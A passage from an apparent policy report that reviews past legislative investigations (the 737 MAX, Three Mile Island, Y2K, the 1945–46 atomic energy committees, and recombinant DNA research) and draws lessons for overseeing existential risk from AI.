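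Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, opened an investigation within days of the second crash. A year later, the committee reported in its preliminary findings (2020) that it had sent nine letters requesting records, conducted 20 official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. Past and present employees could also write to the committee through a whistleblower link on its website. When the inquiry ended in September 2020, after 18 months, the committee had held five hearings with more than 20 witnesses and interviewed dozens of current and former Boeing and FAA employees.

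Without the internal records, the committee might have concluded that the crashes resulted from an honest engineering mistake. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety work assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA.

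The records also showed that in 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to closer scrutiny during certification and more pilot training. Boeing later made the software considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, reported that Boeing either dismissed its own employees' safety concerns about MCAS or did too little about them.

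The committee's 245-page report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), called the crashes the "horrific culmination" of faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA (Fortune, 2020). Only the majority's staff prepared it, and the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, dismissed it as partisan. But the committee also released interview transcripts and other records, so readers could check the evidence themselves. Graves himself co-sponsored a bill to reform certification later that month.

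One FAA document is especially relevant to existential risk because it was a forecast. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. DeFazio's committee made the estimate public at a hearing in December 2019. Without having to prove the estimate accurate, the committee could use it to show that officials had expected more deaths and ask them why they had considered a warning to pilots sufficient. A committee with an AI company's internal risk estimates could ask the company's managers similar questions.

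Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a spending law that President Trump signed on 27 December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Under the act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf. Supervisors who interfere with those employees' work face fines. The act also protects whistleblowers who work for manufacturers.

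The act also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, pumps in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped working. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated and partly melted, but little radiation reached the public.

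President Jimmy Carter set up a commission on 11 April under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months. At the same time, the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear regulation, under Gary Hart of Colorado, ran its own investigation. Hart's subcommittee already had subpoena power, but the commission lacked it until Congress granted it on 23 May.

The commission ended up with some stronger powers than the Senate's. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-12* (1979) let it subpoena the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and companies and individuals. It could also order an inspection of the plant, whereas the Senate's rules cover only witnesses and documents. With the attorney general's approval, it could make witnesses answer questions even if they invoked the Fifth Amendment, but their answers could not then be used to prosecute them.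 But if anyone refused to obey, the commission needed the attorney general to take the case to court, whereas the Senate could send its own lawyers.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also had more staff than a subcommittee normally does. Its full-time staff grew to more than 60, including engineers, physicists and lawyers, many of them from government agencies such as NASA. They took over 150 depositions, reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and obtained computer analyses from several national laboratories, according to the commission's *Commission Operations and Methodology*. An inquiry into AI agents would need technical work on a similar scale, which few congressional committees could do.

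Even this commission could not see inside the damaged reactor, so its report left open how much of the fuel had melted. Cameras and samples later showed, in the 1980s, that about half the core had melted. An AI system's internal workings can be just as hard to inspect, even for investigators with full access to the company.

To study how the accident could have been worse, Kemeny's staff started with what had happened and asked what would have followed if one more thing had gone wrong. Some of the sequences they ran ended better than the real accident, and some released more radiation, though not enough to endanger the public. In the most severe, the fuel melted through the reactor vessel and reached the floor of the containment building. The staff calculated that the building and the rock beneath it would very probably have held most of the radioactivity, but this calculation was close to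 the limits of what engineers then knew, and the commission admitted that it could not be certain.

The investigators also looked for similar earlier accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same sequence at full power could damage the core. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants before the 1979 accident.

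The valve's history is much stronger evidence than the calculations about molten fuel. It showed that the dangerous sequence could recur, that conditions could make it worse and that the people who knew about it had failed to act. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could support a similar argument about serious accidents, though not about extinction, if investigators found earlier, smaller incidents at OpenAI or another developer.

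*Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, compared reports on the accident from eight groups and found that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, bad procedures and inadequate training. The NRC had known about many of these weaknesses for some time but had not considered most of them important.

Hart's subcommittee and a House subcommittee held a joint hearing on the commission's report on 31 October 1979 (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident*, 1979). Congress then used the NRC's funding bill to change the law. The House approved the final version by 386 votes to 9 (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 951*), and Carter signed it on 30 June 1980, 15 months after the accident. The NRC's legal director, Shapar, told colleagues that the act made substantive changes to the laws governing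 the agency (*Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act*, 1980).

The act raised the maximum fine for a safety violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and made new operating licences conditional on emergency plans for the surrounding area. The NRC made many other changes under powers it already had, including detailed rules on emergency planning within about ten miles of a plant. Hart's subcommittee did not publish its full report until the summer of 1980, around the time the bill became law. Its members' questioning of witnesses and help in drafting the bill therefore probably mattered more than the report.

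### The Year 2000 problem, 1998–2000

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, as the Senate's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* explains, but many were still running in the late 1990s. A computer that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate a bill or shut down, and nobody knew how far such faults would spread through banks, power grids and hospitals.

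The Senate created a special committee on the Year 2000 problem on 2 April 1998, with Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, as chair and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice-chair. That June, Bennett said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The committee was investigating a forecast and could not know for nearly two years whether it was right.

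The committee held 35 hearings, many of them on a single part of the economy, and sent hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies, partly to prompt action. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it claimed that the letters had helped to move responsibility from technical staff to top managers. That is plausible, since a chief executive who has to answer a senator will at least ask staff about the repairs. But the committee was judging its own work, and managers were also hearing from regulators, customers and their own lawyers.

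Companies were reluctant to discuss their progress because customers might sue over a statement that turned out to be wrong. Bennett introduced a bill that led to the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998, which limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith. This protection encouraged companies to share information without Congress having to subpoena each one. A second law, the Y2K Act of July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and gave companies more reason to fix problems before going to court.

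The committee's first full report, in February 1999, assessed readiness sector by sector, from electricity and water to hospitals, telephones, transport and banks. The committee expected some disruption but no major or lasting breakdown of essential services in the United States. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, health care was notably behind, and the committee expected the worst effects abroad and was particularly concerned about Russia's nuclear power and missile systems. The committee's staff also warned in the Senate's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that emergency planning for computer failures was just beginning.

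These ratings ranked sectors by preparedness but did not give probabilities of failure. They helped the committee decide where to apply pressure, which was most of what it needed. They also went out of date quickly and depended heavily on self-reporting by organisations. For the night of 31 December 1999, the government set up a centre that rated each sector green, yellow or red as reports came in, and the committee's staff had a desk there.

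Very little happened. A computer fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and a military satellite intelligence system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Some slot machines in Delaware stopped working. Organisations fixed most of the faults quickly, and the committee disbanded on 29 February 2000.

The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on Year 2000 repairs, and people still disagree about whether they were worth the money. The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent worldwide had been wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems.

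The committee admitted that the quiet outcome abroad had surprised it and offered several explanations. Other countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than it had realised, often with tools and experience from the United States. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign offices. Some organisations had set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. Some countries had also kept quiet about failures, as 32 of them reported no incidents to an international centre even though reliable news services had reported some there. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported that Bennett told the Senate many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

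Several of these explanations support the sceptics' case. If a country could get by with late repairs, clocks set back and extra staff on duty, repairing nearly everything early was not the only safe course. But the late starters could work quickly partly because others had started early, and the United States depended more on computers than they did. The strongest evidence of exaggeration concerns the chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had brought the predicted rate down to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower.

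Bennett and Dodd did not have that figure in 1998. Given the estimates they did have, a large repair effort was reasonable, particularly for hospitals, power and banking. Some of the $100 billion probably went on systems that organisations could safely have fixed after they failed, and some paid for new equipment they would have bought anyway. The sharp fall in the chip estimate is also a good reason to pay for tests early, before spending most of the money.

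A committee on existential risk from AI would have a harder job. In 1998 everyone knew the date and understood the basic fault, and engineers could test a computer by moving its clock forward. There is no agreed date for a disaster caused by AI and no comparable test for it. If the disaster never came, people could argue about whether precautions had prevented it, as they still do about the Year 2000 problem, but there would be no date after which they could safely stop worrying.

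The table measures the time from the event that prompted each investigation to the law. The Year 2000 problem had no such event, so the table counts from the creation of the committee.

| | *Titanic* | Boeing 737 MAX | Three Mile Island | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sinking, 15 April 1912 | Second crash, 10 March 2019 | Reactor accident, 28 March 1979 | Forecast of computer failures on 1 January 2000 |
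| Investigators | Senate Commerce subcommittee | House Transportation Committee | Senate nuclear regulation subcommittee; separate presidential commission | Senate special committee |
| Main tools | Subpoenas and hearings | Letters, interviews, hearings and a whistleblower link | Hearings; the commission also took depositions and ran technical analyses | Hearings, letters and regular contact with industry |
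| Main evidence | Testimony from the line's chairman, officers and crew | About 600,000 pages of records | Plant records, depositions and computer analyses | Testimony and organisations' reports on their own readiness |
| Main findings | Too few lifeboats, many of them not full; a nearby ship did not help | Faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak FAA oversight | Failures of equipment, training and regulation, many of them known beforehand | Real threat, uneven readiness; later, few serious failures |
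| Resulting law | Radio laws of 1912; lifeboat rule in the Seamen's Act of 1915 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | NRC authorisation act of 1980 | Disclosure act of 1998; Y2K Act of 1999 |
| Time to law | 3 to 4 months for radio; almost 3 years for lifeboats | 21 months | 15 months | 6 months for the first law; 15 for the second |

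## Atomic energy: the Senate special committee of 1945 and the joint committee that followed

In October 1945 the Senate created a special committee to study atomic energy. The committee depended on the army for information, and the army treated most of what it knew as secret. The Year 2000 committee, by contrast, could write to any company and ask about its repairs. Congress had paid for the atomic bomb largely without knowing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), the government hid the money in several agencies' budgets during the war, and the chairs of four committees approved it in confidence.

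### How McMahon got his committee

On 6 September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a board of federal officials. The same day, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a resolution to have a joint committee study the subject first. The Senate adopted Vandenberg's resolution three weeks later without debate, but President Truman's allies in the House preferred to leave the subject to existing committees, and the House never acted on it.

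Truman wanted a law quickly. On 3 October Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had written. It would have created a powerful commission, open to heavy military influence, to run all atomic research and production. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, which worked smoothly with the department. Several senators objected that sending it to the Senate's own Military Affairs Committee would suggest that atomic energy was useful only for war.

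The dispute gave McMahon the chance to propose a special committee of the Senate alone. He won over Vandenberg, whose own plan had failed, and the Senate approved the committee on 22 October. It had 11 members. Some senators had wanted 18, but Vandenberg argued that a small group would work faster and that the army would be more willing to trust it with secrets. Unlike most temporary committees, it could send bills to the Senate floor, so the senators who heard the evidence could write the law.

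McMahon became chair even though supporters of the May-Johnson bill pressed for a more senior senator. His colleagues weren't all allies. The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946* lists Johnson himself and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral, among the members.

### Learning the physics

The committee hired the physicist Edward Condon as scientific adviser and James Newman, a lawyer who also wrote about mathematics, as special assistant. Condon had left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in 1943 after a few weeks, partly because he disliked the security rules of General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Condon understood the subject and was unlikely to accept all of the army's claims without question.

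Hearings opened on 27 November and continued almost daily until 20 December. Groves testified on the second day and put the dead and missing at 70,000 to 120,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 to 45,000 in Nagasaki (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). He said that the bombs had left no radioactivity in either city and that radiation at the moment of the explosions had caused relatively few casualties. He said doctors had told him that dying from radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". McMahon asked why the War Department kept stressing that radiation had caused few casualties, as if it thought radiation deaths would have been morally wrong.

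Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped to assemble the bombs and then inspected the ruins, testified on 6 December. He agreed that little radioactivity remained on the ground in Japan, because the bombs had exploded high in the air, but said the initial radiation could pass through a foot of concrete. A government survey in 1946 attributed perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the deaths to radiation, which would be more than 16,000 people even on Groves's lowest count of the dead.

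Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado kept interrupting Morrison with basic questions. He asked how well lead stopped radiation, and Morrison said an inch of it was as effective as about ten inches of concrete. The blast produced winds of 1,000 miles an hour, compared with about 120 in a hurricane. Millikin also asked whether the large buildings of lower Manhattan would contain an explosion, and Morrison thought they might reduce the area of damage somewhat.

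Morrison's main point to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy was that "war can now destroy not cities, but nations." A conventional raid on a Japanese city took up to a thousand bombers and shiploads of fuel and incendiaries, while an atomic attack took one plane and about 25 people from Los Alamos. He argued that no country could build a thousand bases for conventional raids, but he could imagine a thousand atomic bombs.

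### What the executive kept secret

The army did not tell the committee how many bombs it had or how fast it could make more. McMahon was cautious even about the New Mexico test, which the press had described, and began one question to Groves with "If it is a permissible question". The committee could manage without the figures because it mainly had to decide who should control atomic energy, and scientists could explain what a bomb did without revealing how to build one.

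Nobody told the committee about the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret that mattered more to the bill than the missing stockpile figures. In it, President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The senators could allow for the missing figures because they knew they existed, but they had no reason to ask about an agreement they had never heard of. They went on to write a law that cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. Leading members of Congress learned of the agreement in 1947 and were furious, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

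### From the May-Johnson bill to the 1946 act

The House Military Affairs Committee approved the May-Johnson bill in November 1945, but Truman soon privately withdrew his support. The bill gave the commission's administrator broad authority and made it hard for a president to dismiss him or the commissioners. Scientists were also campaigning against it, because many had resented Groves's wartime restrictions and wanted to exchange ideas freely. McMahon's hearings started too late to have influenced Truman much, but they gave McMahon time to write a replacement bill, which he introduced on 20 December.

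On 2 February 1946 Truman urged McMahon to get a law passed "with utmost speed" (Truman 1946). The committee spent about ten more weeks on the bill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history by the Department of Energy, Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He also believed more eminent people would serve as commissioners if the job were part-time.

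McMahon kept full-time commissioners and the president's power to dismiss them, but he had to compromise on the military's role. The final act created a liaison committee of officers that could take objections to the secretaries of war and the navy. It also put an officer in charge of the commission's weapons division.

Groves got most of what he wanted on secrecy. McMahon's first version of the bill had a section on the dissemination of information. The act replaced it with a section on the control of information, which created a category of "restricted data" and set penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to injure the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February, while the committee was at work.

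Scientists had told the senators that there was no secret to guard, since other countries could work out the physics. Time's *The Congress* reported that the senators still agreed on keeping the secret and argued mainly about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The hearings helped settle who would run the programme but did not weaken the belief that secrecy would work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped, which gave the senators some justification for wanting secrecy, but the American monopoly had lasted only four years.

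The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 1 June 1946. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried and failed to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee, and the bill passed on 20 July by more than three to one. The House mostly debated patents, private business and whether a civilian commission could keep secrets. A conference of both chambers largely restored the Senate's text, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

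### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The act created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a permanent Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could be from the same party. Congress hardly discussed the committee before creating it, but the Congressional Research Service calls it one of the most powerful committees in congressional history.

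The joint committee's most unusual right was that the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The commission had to volunteer information that most committees would have to know to ask for. Officials could not easily ignore this duty because it was in a statute and not merely a resolution. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

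All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, which sent identical reports to both chambers. The few times the House and Senate passed different versions, the committee's own members negotiated the compromise. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while the law allowed most standing committees ten, and it could also borrow people from the agencies. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions, such as sharing restricted data with other countries, to the committee and then wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional.

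Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, and the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons abroad. He learned how many weapons there were, and where, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, according to a New York Times report that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the commission to expand its programmes. In the mid-1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat on the committee, led the opposition to him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the next year Anderson helped to persuade the Senate to reject him as commerce secretary. The statutory duty to keep the committee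 informed was more effective because senators were willing to punish an official who evaded it.

Critics charged that the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, had complained in 1960 that nobody knew which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977, after other committees had taken over parts of its work.

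The joint committee's defenders can point to the 9/11 Commission, which in 2004 suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence. Admirers credit the joint committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile naval officers, and with most of the progress in civilian nuclear power. These examples show that it was effective, but they don't answer the charge that it was a promoter of atomic energy, because each is something it helped to get built. Its members all believed in nuclear power, and other committees lacked the restricted data to check their judgement. The critics were largely right about civilian reactors, but the committee also held public hearings on radiation and nuclear war, which it would have avoided if it had only been interested in promotion.

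### The fallout hearings of 1957

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. By 1957 many people feared that fallout from weapons tests was harming them too. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee's subcommittee on radiation, wrote to Strauss that he hoped open hearings would lead to a better understanding of the problem (Holifield, 1957). He enclosed an outline and guidance for witnesses.

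The hearings took eight days in May and June. The printed record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The nature of radioactive fallout and its effects on man* (1957), runs to 2,216 pages. It includes British and World Health Organization reports as well as testimony from American scientists. Most exchanges were polite, but the witnesses disagreed about whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation did no harm.

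Estimates of deaths from fallout depended heavily on whether radiation had a safe threshold, because fallout gave a very small dose to a very large number of people. If there was a threshold and the doses were below it, nobody would die. Without one, a one in 100,000 risk of death per person would mean about 29,000 deaths among the 2.9 billion people then alive.

The physicist Ralph Lapp discussed workers who had painted watch dials with radium and swallowed some when they licked their brushes to a point. *Congressional Hearings on the Effects of Nuclear Fallout* (2009), a blog post that attacks the geneticists who testified, treats the dial painters as evidence for a threshold dose below which radiation does no harm. Edward Lewis, one of those geneticists, had just published an analysis of leukaemia in which he found no sign of such a threshold. Both kinds of evidence came mostly from people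 who had received far higher doses than fallout gave. A study of a few thousand workers could not have detected a risk of one in 100,000, so the subcommittee had no way to settle the argument.

The United States suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, and a 1963 treaty banned them in the atmosphere. The hearings gave both sides of the debate shared evidence, but public protest and diplomacy with the Soviet Union probably did more to bring about the suspension and the treaty.

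### The nuclear war hearings of 1959

Two years later Holifield's subcommittee tried to estimate how many Americans a nuclear war would kill. It invented an attack on 70 cities and 154 military bases by 263 bombs, with a total yield equal to 1,446 million tons of TNT. James Gavin, a retired general and former head of army research, wrote that the assumptions were "entirely realistic". Because the attack was hypothetical, witnesses could discuss it in public for five days without disclosing war plans.

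The experts first worked out what one bomb would do and then added up the effects across the targets. Frank Shelton, a Defense Department physicist, explained that the areas of blast and burns from different bombs would rarely overlap, so the experts could simply total them. Fallout from several targets would drift downwind onto the same places, so they had to add up the doses there. The table gives some of Shelton's figures from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and about 450 rem over two days would kill roughly half the people exposed.

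| Effect of a bomb exploding at ground level | 1 megaton | 10 megatons |
|---|---|---|
| Brick apartment houses collapse | Within 3 miles | Within 7 miles |
| Second-degree burns on bare skin | Within 9 miles | Within 25 miles |
| Fallout gives 450 rem in 48 hours to people without shelter | 200 square miles | 2,500 square miles |

The blast from a bomb ten times as powerful reached only a little over twice as far, because the distance grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. The area of dangerous fallout grew much faster. Shelton still thought people had become too preoccupied with fallout and were forgetting fire. On a clear day, a 10-megaton bomb could burn exposed skin across about 2,000 square miles, possibly including the most crowded part of a city.

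Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack* reported an estimate of 23 million Americans killed. Later deaths from injuries and radiation would bring the total to about 50 million, more than a quarter of the population. One of the government's secret estimates, described in the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*, was that 12 million Americans would die at once and 60 million within a year. The published total was of similar size, so voters could learn roughly what officials expected.

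Fifty million deaths would be a catastrophe but not human extinction. Shelton also expected worldwide fallout from the assumed war to give a genetic dose of about one rem, far below a lethal dose. Experts can calculate the known effects of a new technology carefully and still miss the most harmful one. The subcommittee did not consider whether smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, because scientists did not publish that idea, later known as "nuclear winter", until 1982.

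Holifield had argued for years that the government should build fallout shelters. Congress did not fund a large programme after the hearings, but it approved about $200 million in 1961 at President Kennedy's request, when a crisis over Berlin had made war seem closer. Congress probably approved the money because of the crisis, though the estimate had strengthened the case for shelters.

The Joint Committee is only a partial model for the Senate AI committee under discussion in late 2026. In 1946 the government owned the bomb factories and held the secret data, so Congress could get access by placing a duty on a single agency. Private companies build the most capable AI models and keep commercial secrets, so a similar law would have to bind each company or give a regulator access to their records. The atomic committees also had physical evidence from two destroyed cities and many tests, which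 let Shelton calculate what larger bombs would do, but nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from AI in the same way.

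## Genetic engineering and dangerous pathogen research: hearings from 1975 to 2025

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the added genes each time it divides and may make the proteins those genes code for. When senators took up the subject in 1975, recombinant DNA was not known to have harmed anyone, so unlike McMahon's committee, they had no victims to study.

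### Asilomar and Kennedy's first hearings

Researchers in the field were the first to call for caution. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers found a much easier way to join DNA, so many laboratories could now do such work. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

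As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions proportional to the estimated danger. The estimates were informed guesses, because hardly anyone had run experiments to measure the risks.

Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, thought the participants were making public policy and "making it in private", according to the law article *Germ-Line Gene Editing*. Journalists had attended the meeting, but the organisers had kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Kennedy held a hearing that April, with witnesses including Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors. The hearing dealt less with particular hazards than with how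 much say the public should have in research. Late in 1975, Kennedy and two Republicans, Richard Schweiker and Jacob Javits, proposed a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but the Senate did not pass their bill that year.

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, announced guidelines that built on the Asilomar plan. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Researchers doing riskier work also had to use weakened strains of *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

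The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal grants, so a drug company spending its own money could ignore them. In July 1976 Kennedy and Javits urged President Gerald Ford to find a way to make everyone comply.

### The Cambridge city council acts first

Half a century before the New York City Council held its hearing on AI, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research while Congress was still discussing it. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for this research in the city, and some of its biologists objected. After a local weekly reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, which happened to be the day of the NIH announcement.

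*Hypothetical Risk*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) film of the hearing, shows Vellucci asking the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Mark Ptashne of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH defended the research, while Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT criticised it.

On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, and decided to set up a review board, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. The city manager, who had to choose the board, wrote to the council that some people had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but that he expected this to create antagonism (City of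 Cambridge, 1976).

He chose residents with no stake in the dispute. According to Cambridge Day, the seven members included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines.

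In February 1977, the council turned the advice of the board's seven laypeople into law. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. He then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance also covered privately funded research, as councillor David Clem recalled in GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). This closed, within Cambridge, the gap that Kennedy had asked the president to close nationwide.

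They were able to do it partly because the question was manageable. The board had to decide whether the proposed precautions were good enough for a few laboratories, which the city could inspect afterwards. It did not have to calculate the chance of an epidemic. But a dangerous bacterium could have spread beyond the city, and Cambridge had no authority over a laboratory in the next town.

The ordinance also covered only research. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans to make recombinant DNA products in Cambridge, and two weeks later the council revived the review board to study manufacturing (McKibben 1980). Some scientists credit the 1976 hearing with making the city a world centre of biotechnology. Clear rules may have reassured companies, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway.

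### The hearings of 1977

By the spring of 1977, most people who followed the subject expected a federal law. A committee of federal agencies had reviewed existing statutes, including the toxic chemicals law, and concluded that Congress needed to pass a new law. Members of Congress eventually introduced 16 bills.

On 17 March 1977, Florida Democrat Paul Rogers's health subcommittee considered three bills on genetic engineering research. Its first witness was Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, 1977). In April, Time's *Doomsday* reported, Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked a Senate subcommittee to restrict the research by law.

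The House Subcommittee on Science, Research, and Technology, under Ray Thornton, an Arkansas Democrat, took longer and considered broader questions. It held 12 days of hearings between March and September, and the printed record, *Science policy implications of DNA recombinant molecular research* (1977), runs to 1,293 pages. Thornton devoted the afternoon of 7 September to the effect of ethics on science policy.

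The most concrete fear in the debate was still Berg's, that *E. coli* carrying toxin or tumour-virus genes might settle in somebody's gut and spread. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, had a more general worry. He admitted that nobody knew whether a hazard existed, but argued that if one did, it would be uniquely irreversible, because people could not recall an organism that had established itself in the wild. His argument resembles the case for taking existential risk seriously even at a low probability. It applies equally to any new organism, so a legislator could not use it alone to decide how much to spend on prevention.

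Other opponents cared more about what genetic engineering might lead to, so no safety rule for bacteria could have satisfied them. Jeremy Rifkin's People's Business Commission, an activist group, disrupted a scientific forum in Washington that March with chants of "We shall not be cloned".

### The evidence that changed minds

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had been among the most cautious scientists in 1974 and had since helped to develop a weakened strain of *E. coli*. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that the evidence now justified looser guidelines. The laboratory strain, K-12, had lived in culture for decades and lost the traits it would need to colonise people and cause disease. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a polemic against regulation, claims that Berg, Cohen and the other originators of the guidelines had also come to think their fears were greatly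 overstated. Curtiss's letter carried weight because he had worked on the problem and changed his mind. A committee that hears from worried AI researchers could usefully ask them which results would change their minds.

In June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that adding foreign DNA could not enable K-12 to cause an epidemic. Critics replied that this left other questions open, such as whether a laboratory worker could fall ill and whether other bacteria were equally harmless. These questions were valid, but fear of an epidemic was the main reason for wanting a national law.

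Cohen then reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own unaided. If so, this had probably been happening in nature for a very long time. His finding was weaker evidence than the work on K-12, because his bacteria had done it under laboratory conditions that favoured the result, and because something that happens in nature can still be dangerous. But it had more effect in Congress. In September Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill, citing Cohen's findings.

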